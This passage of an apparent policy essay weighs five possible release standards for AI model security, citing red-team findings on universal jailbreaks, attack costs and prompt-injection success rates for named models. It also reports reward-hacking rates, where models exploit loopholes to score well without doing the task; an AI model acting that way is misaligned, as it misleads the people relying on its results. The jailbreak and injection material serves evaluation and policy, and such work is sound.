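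President Trump signed the September accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An outside auditor could help a lot if the companies let it publish unfavorable findings, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it sets no minimum level of security for models.

### Candidate standards

Existing law does not specify how high the standard for release should be. Five plausible standards have come up repeatedly in the debate, and this section considers how each would affect the models people use.

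Requiring that a model have no jailbreaks at all would amount to a ban, because nobody can meet that standard without ruining the product. Resilient Cyber reports that in June Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof extending Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI guardrails. It concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The difficulty arises because guardrails must also let useful requests through. The newsletter's informal version, that finite rules can't cover infinitely many phrasings, omits this condition, without which the single rule "refuse everything" would cover them all. With the condition included, the result fits what testers have found in practice. A regulator might want to ban some models, but it would be more honest to do so openly than to set a standard they can't meet.

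One possible standard is that testers find no universal jailbreak. This would have allowed the release of Fable 5 and, depending on the tester, GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's July search found no universal jailbreak in either model, while UK AISI, with inside information from OpenAI, found one in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard must specify who searches, for how long and with what access, because otherwise it rewards companies for not looking very hard.

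FAR.AI has proposed a modest standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that the attacks are already public and other developers already stop them, so a model that fails is less secure than its competitors have shown is possible. That is a good argument against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. The standard also gives companies a common yardstick. Until now, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* observes, they have usually compared each model with its own predecessor. However, a model that matches its best competitor may still be too insecure to release if that competitor's safeguards are inadequate.

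Any result also goes out of date. FAR.AI tested Fable 5, but Anthropic now sells a successor on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Developers update classifiers between versions too. A serious rule would require a new search after every change that could weaken the safeguards.

One standard would require that an attack on a model cost more than a set threshold. At $10,000, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on FAR.AI's estimates, and the other two models would fail by a wide margin. At $30,000, none of the four could be shown to pass, because FAR.AI's search stopped at the equivalent of $14,200. A regulator could set the threshold according to the harm, with a much higher one for biological weapons than for petty fraud.

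The main weakness of this standard is that a jailbreak can cost less to use than to find. If a group spends $50,000 finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the cost comes to $50 each. The standard should therefore also cover how quickly the developer notices and fixes a published jailbreak.

A release could be required to **add no risk over existing models**, the standard Anthropic appealed to in defending Fable 5. This standard focuses on what a release changes, which is what a regulator ought to care about, but it can give identical models different results. Suppose two companies build identical models with equally weak safeguards. The first to apply for release fails because its model adds a new danger. If it releases the model anyway, or in a country without the rule, the second company passes because the danger already exists.

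By the same reasoning, a poorly protected model could pass if some open-weight model already matches its abilities, while a better protected but more capable model fails. That may correctly describe the risk on the day of release, but it gives developers of less capable models no reason to improve their safeguards. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the baseline at a certain date, or by counting only models that can no longer be withdrawn.

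**Proof.** No general-purpose model could pass today, so this standard is workable only for the software around an agent.

As usually stated, all five standards are mostly about jailbreaks. A model could meet any of the first four and still be easy to hijack or inclined to cheat. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported prompt injection results from Gray Swan's tracker. Attackers compromised the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, or about one success in 650 attacks if the attacks were independent. They compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Even Gemini 4 Argon would fail a standard that allowed no successful injections.

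The same tracker measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google therefore has the model that is hardest to hijack and, in a different product line, one with among the highest rates of reward hacking. A single pass mark for security would hide this difference, and a customer who wants an agent to read email needs a different measure from one who wants it to fix code unsupervised. At the least, a release standard would need separate limits for misuse, hijacking and unauthorised actions, with tighter limits for models that can act without approval.

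For misuse, which the five candidates mainly address, the comparison comes out like this. The July results concern models that have since had successors.

| Standard | Which models would pass | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak at all | None | A search that could never be complete | Bans every useful model, or rewards one that refuses everything |
| No universal jailbreak found | Fable 5 in July; GPT-5.6 Sol with one tester but not another | A fixed amount of searching by skilled outsiders, repeated after each change | A weak search passes a weak model |
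| Attack cost above a threshold | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $10,000; none shown to pass at $30,000 | Prices for several kinds of attacker, including adaptive ones | One published jailbreak brings the cost close to zero |
| No added risk over existing models | Probably models that open-weight ones have already matched; disputed for Fable 5 | Tests of the same tasks on a list of available models | Each careless release makes the next one easier to justify |
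| Proof | No general-purpose model | A formal definition of harm and a certificate covering every input | Blocks release indefinitely, or proves the wrong property |
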